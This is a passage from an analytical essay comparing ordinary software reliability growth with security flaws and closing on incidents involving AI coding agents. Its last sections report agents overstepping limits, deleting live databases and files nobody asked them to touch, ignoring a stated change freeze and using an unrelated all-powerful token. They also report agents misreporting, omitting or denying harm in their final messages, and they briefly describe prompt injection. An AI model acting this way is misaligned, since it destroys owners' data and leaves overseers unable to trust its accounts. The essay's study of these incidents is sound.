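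OpenBSD therefore did show slow reliability growth, but over calendar time, whereas the failure-rate model counts hours of use. People find these flaws by searching for them, and nobody recorded how much searching was done. If fewer people examined the old code as the years passed, reports would have fallen even if many flaws remained. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so effort and results are hard to separate. OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter picked it because, if even its flaws had kept coming at the same pace, those of less carefully written products presumably would too. A decline in OpenBSD doesn't show that other products improve.

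*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers a longer period and a second product, with 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. In both products the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell from release to release, although the newest releases look better than they are because people have had little time to find their flaws. Old code slowly gets cleaner, but the density of flaws in newly added code went up and down with no clear improvement. The first premise holds for software as a whole, but it is too pessimistic for a stable, maintained product.

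Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, while the easy ones are still there. Exploitable flaws often follow the opposite pattern. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 widely used products. For each release, it compared the wait from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the wait from the first flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 431 releases (62%), and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

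Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period to the time attackers need to learn a program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found also affected earlier versions, so it had not been easy to find. Releases whose first flaw was new had almost twice the ratio of releases whose first flaw was inherited, as one would expect if attackers already knew the old code. Windows XP had 28 reported vulnerabilities in its first year and 119 about six years later, in the year when its successor, Vista, was new, whereas a payroll program would be expected to crash less often after six years of repairs.

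The effect is smaller than it may seem from the 62% figure. If flaws turned up at random at a steady rate, the first wait would still be the longer one in half of all releases. The 700 releases are also not independent, because one inherited flaw can be the first discovery in several versions at once. Even so, there is no sign of the early rush of discoveries that reliability growth would predict.

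### Causes that need an attacker

Two reasons for this record involve an intelligent opponent. One is that an attacker can seek out bugs that ordinary use almost never triggers. A payroll program that nobody wants to attack, running on an office computer with no outside connection, might have 300,000 lines of code. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog about computing and policy, offers a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of industrial code, so the program would have about a hundred. They would stay in it as long as the firm used it, and the clerks would hardly ever notice one.

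The other reason is that attackers adapt after each fix. Cross-site scripting, a common website flaw, is an example. Suppose an attacker posts a customer review containing a small program on a shop's website, and the website copies the review into its page. Each reader's browser then runs the program as if the shop had written it, and the program can act in the reader's account.

The lasting remedy is for the site, when it builds the page, to replace every character that a browser could read as the start of a command with a code that only displays the character. The right code depends on where in the page the text will appear. The browser then shows any program in the review as harmless text. A filter that rejects reviews with known harmful text can miss attacks, because there are many ways to write a program that a browser will run. This is why elspood's client kept failing its annual test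 however complicated its filter became.

According to *Security Mindset*, the industry spent a long time learning what doesn't solve this problem before people understood the correct fix. People often have to see many examples of a flaw before the basic remedy is clear. In 2004, Ariel Waissbein defended the search for holes on similar grounds, in a message that Rescorla (2004) answered on a mailing list. He argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and builds a theory around them. Rescorla's counts could not have included that benefit, because it goes to software that people write later. People can also know the remedy without applying it everywhere. For example, Shi and colleagues list 28 cross-site scripting flaws in Firefox between 2011 and 2020.

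If nobody attacked the shop, the same defect would be only a nuisance. A review that says a shoe runs small in "sizes <40" might garble the page, and a customer would complain. The shop might make a crude fix that handles only this case, and the fix would probably last because no customer would be trying to get around it.

### Causes that do not need an attacker

Four other causes would operate without any attacker, though attackers make most of them worse.

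Companies take less care when someone else suffers from the failures. elspood found that the most reliable predictor of an organisation's security defect rate was how far its leaders supported and rewarded security work. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect report without fixing the defect. Leaders have less reason to go that far when customers or strangers bear the damage, as they did at TJX. Similarly, if the payroll program paid too little into employees' pensions, the employees would lose money, and the firm that chose the program might not notice for years. But a crash on payday hurts the firm itself, which complains to the maker or buys another program. This cause therefore matters for a product that nobody attacks mainly when the product's failures harm people other than the buyer.

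Buyers also struggle to see how secure a product is, so they won't pay more for a more secure one. Even published flaw counts mislead them, as OpenSSL's would have. Ozment and Schechter describe proposals for a market in reports of undiscovered vulnerabilities, where prices would show how much work it takes to find a flaw in each product. Some firms were already buying such reports in 2006, but they kept their prices secret. Buyers of a payroll program can judge its reliability more easily, because one that crashes every week soon gets a bad reputation. But they can't see the risk of a rare disaster, so a program that would erase every record once in 100,000 years of running looks the same to them as one that never would.

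Old code and late patches keep known flaws in use. In OpenBSD, 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed in seven and a half years. Clark and colleagues quote the makers of a commercial bug-finding tool, who say developers leave such code alone because changing it, even to fix a bug, may break something. Leaving old code alone is sensible for the payroll program, because years of use have already exposed most of the bugs its users trigger. But when a program is under attack, those years have also given attackers time to study its code.

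Customers are slow for similar reasons. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier notes that large organisations test each update before installing it, because it might break their systems, and that some devices cannot be updated at all. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) gives the example of hardware keys, small devices that prove who is logging in. Google began to use them around 2010 and has since reported no successful phishing of an employee's login. Most companies still rely on passwords, because so many of their older systems are built around them.

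An attacker changes what a delay costs. Announcing an ordinary bug doesn't make it happen more often, but a security patch tells attackers where to look on every machine that lacks it. Rescorla turned this into an argument against publishing some flaws at all. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it together with a patch leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the patch, at a cost of C. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which has probability p. The attacker then does some extra damage in secret, S, before the flaw becomes public and the cost C follows. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

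p × (S + C) > C

Finding and announcing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if attackers were likely enough to find it themselves. If their secret attacks would add 20% to the damage, that probability must be above 83%. Rescorla argued that it is tiny, because two people seldom find the same flaw when the supply of flaws hardly shrinks. The slow decline in the rate at which flaws were found in OpenBSD suggests that the probability is higher than he feared. He also ignored what people could learn from the flaw. The payroll program's maker doesn't have to weigh these risks and can announce every bug it finds.

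Growing complexity is the fourth cause, and it would probably hurt the payroll program most. Ozment and Schechter found an average of 0.0066 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of OpenBSD code, and they cite an estimate of 3 to 6 defects of all kinds per thousand lines of well-written code. If both figures are roughly right, there are several hundred ordinary defects for each reported vulnerability, and a program that doubles in size gains many more ordinary defects than reported vulnerabilities. The evidence that bigger changes bring more vulnerabilities is limited. Across eight versions of OpenBSD, the correlation between the amount of code changed and the number of vulnerabilities was 0.53. That was not statistically significant, but eight versions are too few to rule out a real link.

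### Flaws that AI models find in bulk

Until recently, the number of skilled people looking for vulnerabilities limited how fast they could be found. In 2026 AI models began to remove that limit. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software, and Anthropic published first results on 22 May. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes a count of 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software, 6,202 of which the model estimated to be of high or critical severity. Independent security firms checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 90.6% as real, according to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

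The blog devtake reports that Mozilla released Firefox 150 in April 2026 with fixes for 271 flaws that the model had found. Shi and colleagues had collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities over nine years, or about 180 a year. If the two counts use similar standards, this one release fixed about a year and a half's worth of flaws. Firefox had by then improved measurably for years and had a programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws. The Firefox result makes Anderson's assumption of a large supply of rare bugs, in his example of Paddy and Brian, look more realistic.

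Repairs have gone more slowly. On 8 June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that "almost none" of the vulnerabilities had been patched, that something about the data seemed fishy, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic cites the industry's convention of keeping a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This partly explains the refusal, because flaws that the model found in April or May could still have been secret in early June. Anthropic attributes the missing patches to the limited number of people who can check reports and write and install fixes.

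The stock of flaws in Firefox shrank by about 271. For open-source software as a whole, the evidence up to early June suggests that the stock had barely begun to shrink, because a flaw leaves it only when somebody repairs it. The number of flaws that nobody knew about fell much faster. People are also adding new flaws. Schneier points out that AI-written programs are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because many of the people who commission them don't understand security. He is hopeful about the longer run, since developers could search new software and repair it before anyone uses it, but he is less confident about old software that nobody maintains. Searching the same projects again after the repairs, with an equally capable model, would be a better test of whether the stock is shrinking than any count of first discoveries.

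Schneier also expects attackers to adapt if software flaws become scarce, by tricking users, stealing passwords, or exploiting things that a system allows but its designers never intended.

### Attackers as unpaid testers

Attacks also help defenders. Rescorla argues that any significant number of attacks through a new flaw should alert administrators of the affected systems. He cites an estimate that a flaw stays secret among attackers for about a month on average. Administrators also install patches faster once they know that attacks are under way, as they did during the Code Red worm. Because attackers look for flaws that are useful to them, they tend to expose damaging ones that would have stayed hidden for centuries in ordinary use.

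The payroll program gets no such help. Its makers learn of a rare bug when chance triggers it, and chance is no more likely to trigger a minor bug than an equally rare serious one. If thousands of firms install the program, its makers might not learn of the bug that erases everything until it has done so at one of those firms.

The service is unreliable, though. Intelligence agencies can keep a flaw secret for years, as in Anderson's example. Defenders may ignore the lesson, as elspood's client did. Rescorla also found no good data supporting the common belief that embarrassment pushes software makers to do better, and found some anecdotal evidence against it.

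Companies can get a similar service without suffering a breach by paying rewards for reported flaws or asking their own developers to think like attackers. For every new feature, elspood used to ask development teams for at least three "abuser stories" about how someone might misuse it. A customer might order 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, for example, or try to pay −$100. Either could also be a typing mistake, so the exercise finds some ordinary bugs as well. But outsiders search for vulnerabilities because they can sell or use what they find, and hardly anyone can profit from discovering that an agent would wipe its owner's database under some unusual combination of instructions. Unless the agent's maker pays for that search, the owner will probably discover the problem when the agent wipes the database.

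## How software without attackers became reliable, and where it did not

The makers of ordinary software leave much of the search for bugs to their customers. In the 1970s and 1980s many computer scientists thought that, with this approach, bugs would limit how large programs could grow unless programmers learned to prove mathematically that their code was correct. Professionally written programs seemed to contain one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle bring down a whole system.

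Programs grew anyway, and hardly anyone proved them correct. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, asked why the forecast had failed. He had spent much of his career on methods of proof, so he had no motive to play down the danger. He cites an analysis by Mackenzie of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten, most from a couple of cases in which a program miscalculated radiation doses for cancer patients. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year, yet telephone service had become much more reliable. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, repeated Hoare's question 22 years later, when systems were far larger and formal proof was still uncommon.

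Death counts make software look more reliable than it is, because a word processor can crash every day without hurting anyone, and the programs of 1996 controlled fewer dangerous machines than today's do. The reliability of telephone exchanges is harder to dismiss. The objection to premise 2 relies on cases like these, in which complicated software fails mostly by accident and its owners have made it dependable.

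### Five conditions for reliability growth

Hoare gives much of the credit to careful management, design reviews and tests, and some to methods that let a system tolerate undiscovered bugs. In one telephone system, programs that regularly checked the records in memory and reset suspicious ones to safe values raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Customers didn't notice the occasional lost record, but Hoare says he could hardly recommend the method for air traffic control.

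Hoare found the success of debugging more puzzling. Fixing bugs one by one as they turn up is like swatting the mosquitoes that bite while leaving the swamp where they breed. This fails against mosquitoes, but in programs the rate of new discoveries falls quickly, at least at first. Hoare suggests that bugs behave like two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and a far more numerous one that hardly ever bites. Programmers can remove the first kind and live with the second because customers use even the most general programs in stereotyped ways. Most of the errors on those common paths show up in the first runs, and after that customers report new ones at a low, almost constant rate.

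For this to make a program more reliable, five conditions have to hold:

1. The failures occur often.
2. Somebody notices them.
3. Somebody traces them to their cause.
4. The makers repair the cause.
5. The repair lasts.

The failure-rate model assumes that every condition after the first holds. Attackers undermine the first condition by using bugs that honest customers almost never trigger, and the last condition by looking for another way in.

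Any of the five can also fail without an attacker. The payroll program may underpay pensions for years before anyone notices. A crash that depends on the exact timing of two processes is easy to notice but can be very hard to trace, because it tends to disappear when a programmer tries to reproduce it.

### A few bugs cause most failures

Hoare ended by asking whether anyone had observed his two populations of bugs in practice. IBM had relevant data from the early 1980s, when Ed Adams examined every failure report for nine of its most widely used products over several years and traced each one to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) sorts the bugs he found by how often a user would meet each one, and the table gives the averages for the nine products.

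| How often a user would meet the bug | Share of all bugs repaired | Share of the failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Once in 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Once in 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Once in 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Once in 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Once in 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Once in 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

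The two classes of bugs that are triggered most often contain 1.4% of the bugs and cause 53.7% of the failures. The two classes triggered least often contain 61.6% of the bugs and cause 2.9% of the failures. If IBM had known which bugs to fix, it could have more than halved its customers' failures by fixing about one in seventy. The nine products had very different purposes, but their bugs followed almost the same distribution.

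Adams's figures support Hoare's general idea but not his two populations, because the frequency of bugs falls gradually from one class to the next. Bugs in the most frequent class occur about 3,000 times as often as those in the rarest, while the two groups in the earlier example differ by a factor of a million. Adams's rarest class occurs once in 5,000 years, but there may be rarer bugs. He could only count bugs that somebody had encountered, and one that occurs once in a million years would probably still have been hidden.

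Many programmers design tests to cover every path through the code, which finds bugs that rarely cause failures as readily as bugs that often do. Cobb and Mills argue that tests drawn at random from the usage profile find the bugs that often cause failures first. They estimate that repairing a bug found this way increases the average time between failures over 20 times as much as repairing one found by coverage testing.

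Cobb and Mills also report Adams's finding that, in most cases at IBM, an attempt to fix one failure had introduced the cause of another. They have reason to stress the side effects of debugging, because they recommend a rival method, Cleanroom, in which programmers argue that their code is correct before anyone runs it. Their best example is the IBM Wheelwriter, an electronic typewriter with 63,000 lines of code. Its makers used some of the same ideas, and in more than six years, with millions of users, nobody reported a software failure. But a typewriter's job hardly changes from year to year, and its software is small compared with that of a telephone exchange.

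### A billion computers that report their own crashes

IBM learned of failures from customers who complained. From 1999, Microsoft had the computers report them. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Microsoft's system after ten years, when it covered about a billion machines.

When a program crashes, the computer builds a label from the program's name, its version and the exact place in the code where it crashed. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft, whose servers group reports that probably come from the same bug. Programmers start with the largest groups. If the label isn't enough to find the cause, they can ask for later reports to include a copy of part of the computer's memory. The system also tells the user if a fix already exists, which it did for 47% of crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

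This helps with each of the five conditions, and most of all with the first. A bug that occurs once in 5,000 years of use on one computer would occur 200,000 times a year across a billion computers in constant use. Glerum and colleagues write that the reports exposed bugs in Windows NT and Office that had survived for more than five years because they occurred too rarely to isolate in a laboratory. Before the release of Windows Vista, trial users' reports led programmers to over 5,000 bugs, after automatic tools had already found more than 100,000. In May 2007 an outside company whose software ran in the kernel began to use the reports. Within 30 days it had dealt with its 20 most reported problems, and within five months its share of all kernel crashes had fallen from 7.6% to 3.8%.

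The failures were again concentrated in a few bugs. A system sorted crash reports into groups that roughly matched bugs. In a trial version of Office 2010, half of the reports for Word fell into about 0.3% of the groups, and half of those for Excel into about 1.9%. For PowerPoint, the system may have put as many as 37% of reports in the wrong group. Dark Reading, a security news site, gives Microsoft's estimate that 1% of flaws cause half of all crashes. That is very close to Adams's result for IBM, which came from a different kind of computer a generation earlier.

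Glerum and colleagues also compared crashes in 2004, 2005 and 2006 for several kinds of driver, the software that connects Windows to a device or service. Most kinds caused fewer crashes each year relative to hardware failures, which the researchers assumed, but could not prove, had stayed constant. The exceptions were storage drivers, which got worse for a while for unknown reasons, and antivirus drivers. A printer driver comes out with the printer and then improves with each repair, but the makers of antivirus software are under constant pressure to add features and rewrite it, and every rewrite brings new bugs. That pressure comes largely from attackers, who keep changing their methods, so attackers can make software less reliable even when they don't attack it.

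A system like this detects only failures that a computer can recognise, such as crashes and programs that stop responding. Chillarege (2024) argues that researchers long ago defined software reliability too narrowly, as the absence of such stoppages. The payroll program's underpayment of pensions would never trigger a report, and its makers could see its crash rate fall for years while the underpayments continued.

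### What the hours of use can promise

Suppose the five conditions do hold. Two formulas then put limits on how reliable a program can claim to be. The first applies to a program whose makers repair bugs as users find them, and it comes from Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, a paper of 1996. If a program started with N bugs, then after t hours of use its expected failure rate is at most

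N / (e × t)

where e is about 2.718.

The bound follows from the failure-rate model, in which a bug that causes r failures per hour adds r × exp(−rt) to the expected failure rate after t hours. That amount is greatest when r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t). N bugs can therefore add at most N/(e × t), whatever their individual rates.

At Hoare's upper figure of ten errors per thousand lines, the 300,000-line payroll program starts with 3,000 bugs. If a thousand firms each run it for 2,000 hours in the first year, it runs for 2 million hours in total. At the end of that year its mean time between failures is at least 2.718 × 2,000,000 / 3,000, or about 1,800 hours. Each firm can then expect about one failure a year or fewer.

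Bishop and Bloomfield also considered what happens when their assumptions fail. If only one failure in eight leads to a repair, the bound is eight times as high. A bad repair that replaces one bug with another does little harm in the long run, because the new bug is subject to the same limit once enough time has passed since the repair. A change in use is worse, because when customers start using a part of the program that nobody used before, the program's past hours of use don't count for that part, and the failure rate can jump.

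The bound can also be far too high. For the program with 100 frequent and a million rare bugs, the bound after 10,000 hours of testing is 37 failures per hour, while the true rate is about 0.001. The two figures don't meet until a billion hours of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to be within a factor of ten for realistic programs, because the rates of their bugs are spread more evenly, like those of the bugs Adams counted.

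The other formula applies to a program that has never failed and needs no estimate of the number of bugs. Suppose a program fails with probability p on each run, independently of other runs. It passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. So after n runs without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but no lower. A thousand such runs support a rate below about 0.3%, and a rate below one in a million requires about three million.

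The rule assumes that the tester has sampled the right conditions. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 copies of the calendar program every day for three years that contain no 29 February. It records 1,095,000 clean runs, and the rule appears to support a failure rate below one in 365,000. The true long-run rate is one day in 1,461, about 250 times that bound. The runs weren't independent, because all the copies saw the same dates. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo show how to correct the bound when the mix of tests differs from the mix in real use, but someone must first know that the two differ.

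### When everyone depends on the same component

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, put more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update was for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon needs frequent updates on new methods of attack, and CrowdStrike sends them directly to its customers' machines.

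CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the computers crashed because the program expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21, which made the program read memory it should not have touched. The mismatch had existed since CrowdStrike released the feature in February. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* describes how earlier updates had worked because none of them required the program to look at the 21st field. The update of 19 July was the first that did, so five months of use on millions of machines had provided no evidence that the program could handle that field.

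CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the bug, so by the definitions used here it was not a vulnerability, and the outage was an accident. Most of the five conditions held very well afterwards. Everybody noticed the failure, the company found the cause, and it says that this failure can't happen again. About 99% of the Windows machines were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The frequency condition did not hold, because the bug had never caused a failure until it caused millions at once, so nobody had a small mishap to learn from.

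The outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 also came from a rare coincidence. Amazon rents computing power and storage to other companies, many of which rely on its data centres in northern Virginia. According to Amazon's public account, the outage began in an automatic system that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, one of its databases. Two copies of a program were working on the same list of addresses. One ran unusually late and replaced the current list with an old version just as the other was deleting old versions, which left the list empty. Computers could then no longer find the database, and the automatic system couldn't repair the error. Engineers restored the addresses by hand within about three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on the database took much of the day to recover. Apps including Snapchat and Signal also went down. Amazon switched off the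 automatic system worldwide until it could remove the flaw.

Heavy use makes these accidents both rare and widespread. A component with millions of users soon runs under every common condition, and its maker fixes the bugs that those conditions trigger. The remaining bugs appear only under unusual conditions, but when such a condition arises, they can affect every user because all of them depend on the same code.

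Suppose a million shops each run their own software, and each shop's system is down for one hour a year at a random time. On average, about 114 shops are down at any moment, and their customers can go to another shop. If all the shops move to a shared service that is down for one hour every ten years, each has a tenth of the downtime, and no owner has a reason to regret the move. But once in ten years, all million shops close for the same hour, and customers have nowhere else to go.

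A company can limit the damage from a bug it hasn't found, for example by sending each update to a few thousand machines and waiting before sending it to the rest. If the update is faulty, the accident is small and the company can learn from it. But CrowdStrike's updates exist to stop new attacks, and the other customers lack the new protection while they wait.

### Why firms stop at tolerable reliability

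Hoare concludes that past a certain point, the customer and the supplier both do better if nobody reports or repairs rare errors. Once customers' error reports have settled at a low, steady rate, programmers often find that the circumstances that caused a typical error are unlikely to recur for 5,000 years. If they find a hundred such errors a year, the code must contain about half a million. Even if they repaired every error they found and never introduced a new bug, lowering the error rate by 20% would take a thousand years.

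A simple example shows why a supplier might leave a rare bug unfixed. Suppose the bug affects each of 10,000 customers once in 5,000 years on average, or two failures a year in total, and each failure costs a customer $1,000. A repair costs $20,000 to write and test, and could break something else. It would take ten years to pay for itself, and the supplier will probably have replaced the program by then.

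Often the program doesn't reach that steady state. Hoare observes that suppliers frequently release a new version first, and the error rate shoots up again. Customers will put up with some crashes to get new features, so a supplier that spent the money on removing the last bugs instead might well lose customers to a competitor. Hoare also cites a report that comprehensive testing of critical space software raised costs about fourfold.

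A firm can more easily tolerate crashes when it both suffers them and chooses the software. Hoare writes that in every branch of industry, error rates have fallen dramatically when whoever made the error, rather than the customer, had to pay for it. Makers of certified aircraft and medical software, for example, have reasons to make it more reliable because they must satisfy a regulator before they can sell it. Most other software only has to be reliable enough that customers don't leave, and the bugs that remain include any that would do great harm but have not yet done so.

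### Ten catastrophes a year

The program with 100 frequent bugs and a million rare ones can illustrate how much harm this might do. Suppose 100 of the rare bugs are catastrophic, meaning that each would do enormous damage the first time it occurred. Each occurs once in a billion hours, so one of the 100 occurs about every 10 million hours. A single copy running day and night would have a catastrophic failure about once in 1,100 years, and its owner would be right to call it safe enough for one office.

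If 11,400 copies run all year, they accumulate about 100 million hours. At one catastrophe per 10 million hours, that is about ten catastrophes a year.

If the makers repair each catastrophic bug perfectly after its first strike, the numbers fall over time:

| Expected catastrophes | Fleet running 100 million hours a year | Fleet running 1 billion hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year | 9.5 | 63 |
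| In the fifth year | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| In the tenth year | 3.9 | less than 0.01 |
| In all ten years | 63 | 100 |

The larger fleet becomes safe sooner because its catastrophes happen at a faster rate. This is ordinary reliability growth, and the last four conditions all hold, but each repair requires one catastrophe. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of catastrophe. A company can survive ten lost databases a year among 11,400 customers, but although the arithmetic is the same, ten chemical plant explosions a year would be much harder to accept.

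The figure of 100 catastrophic bugs is invented, and the result is proportional to it. With only one such bug, the smaller fleet would have a catastrophe about once in ten years. Nobody knows the right number for a real program, and its makers can't easily find out by watching it run. In its first year, the smaller fleet would have about 95,000 failures from rare bugs, and fewer than ten would be catastrophes. Almost every one of these bugs would cause only one failure, so sorting the bugs by number of reports would not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Glerum and colleagues treated any group with a single crash report as a filing error, because they had found in ten years that real bugs always turn up more than once. That rule is sensible with a billion computers, but in a fleet of 11,400 it would discard the first report of nearly every rare bug.

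## What reckless mishaps by AI agents look like

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. About 30 hours later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Within days, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each company had a reason to blame the other, so the points on which they agree are fairly reliable.

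According to Crane, this is what happened:

1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details.
3. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
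4. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
5. The agent sent Railway a single command. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the volume held both the live database and its backups. All this took nine seconds.

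On Saturday morning, people came to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and that the command took effect at once. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but not one made by a program. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window now covers deletions made by programs too.

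Crane wrote that the backups were deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and that the customer has all its data back. Crane posted before the recovery, so both men may have honestly reported what they knew. The later account, which Tom's Hardware also reported, is the better one for counting losses. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, gives the earlier account, with all backups deleted and significant data loss.

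They also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, the narrowest limited to a single project, but admits that Railway's design made the broadest one the easiest to create. He doesn't mention a token that could only change domains, the kind Crane thought he had.

Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch and the nine seconds. Abdelwahab repeats that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, but Railway's records could show only the command it received, not what the agent had been doing before.

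### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and it listed the principles it had violated. Crane describes this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and headlines around the world called it a confession.

A language model writes such an answer as it writes any other text, by continuing what came before, which here was a record of the deletion, a set of rules and a question about why the deletion had happened. An apology that lists the broken rules is a natural continuation, whether or not the rules played any part in the deletion. The longest rule the model quotes forbids destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, which suggests that the model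 was fitting rules to the accusation. The guess about staging is plausible and would explain how a task in a test copy destroyed live data, but the answer adds no evidence for it.

Agents' accounts of their own accidents are generally unreliable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) rebuilt reported accidents as offline simulations and ran current models in them. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of its 49 harmful sessions. The study therefore ignored what the agents said and used ordinary code to inspect the files and databases afterwards.

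### Other deletions

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a platform for writing software, deleted the live database of the company SaaStr. The user had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Wang and colleagues also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that removed the whole live system of DataTalks.Club. In another case, a head of alignment at Meta gave the OpenClaw assistant access to her inbox and told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

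Such accidents have continued with newer models. The Russian site SecurityLab, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (July 2026), reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it mistook for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The story comes from a Reddit post that its author has since removed.

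The most expensive of these cases may not have involved an AI agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and blamed a failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". TV4 has its own reputation to protect, and it has kept the details private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire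 edit weeks before release*. But only anonymous sources support the claim that an agent did it, and Wang and colleagues list it as one of two reports, out of 253, that conflict with their sources.

In a later, smaller case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. Claude had also found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox.

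| Case | Who vouches for it | Sign of an attacker | Did the agent ignore a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The user, and Replit's chief executive for the deletion | None | Yes, a stated ban on changes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The owner and the hosting company | None | Yes, it deleted storage that nobody had asked it to touch |
| Opus 5 database, July 2026 | One news report | None | Unclear, it confused two databases |
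| 48,218 files, September 2026 | One deleted post | None, but nobody else could check | Unknown |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Unnamed sources, whom the broadcaster contradicts | None | Unknown, and an agent may not have been involved |
| Baude's lecture notes, autumn 2026 | The user, with a screenshot | None | Unclear, because the cause of the deletion is unknown |

The third column is less certain for cases with little reporting. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a web page or file that an agent reads, and the owner may notice only that files are missing. This is unlikely in the PocketOS case, because Crane had the session record and good reason to mention an attacker, but we can't rule it out for the Reddit post.

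### Counting the accidents

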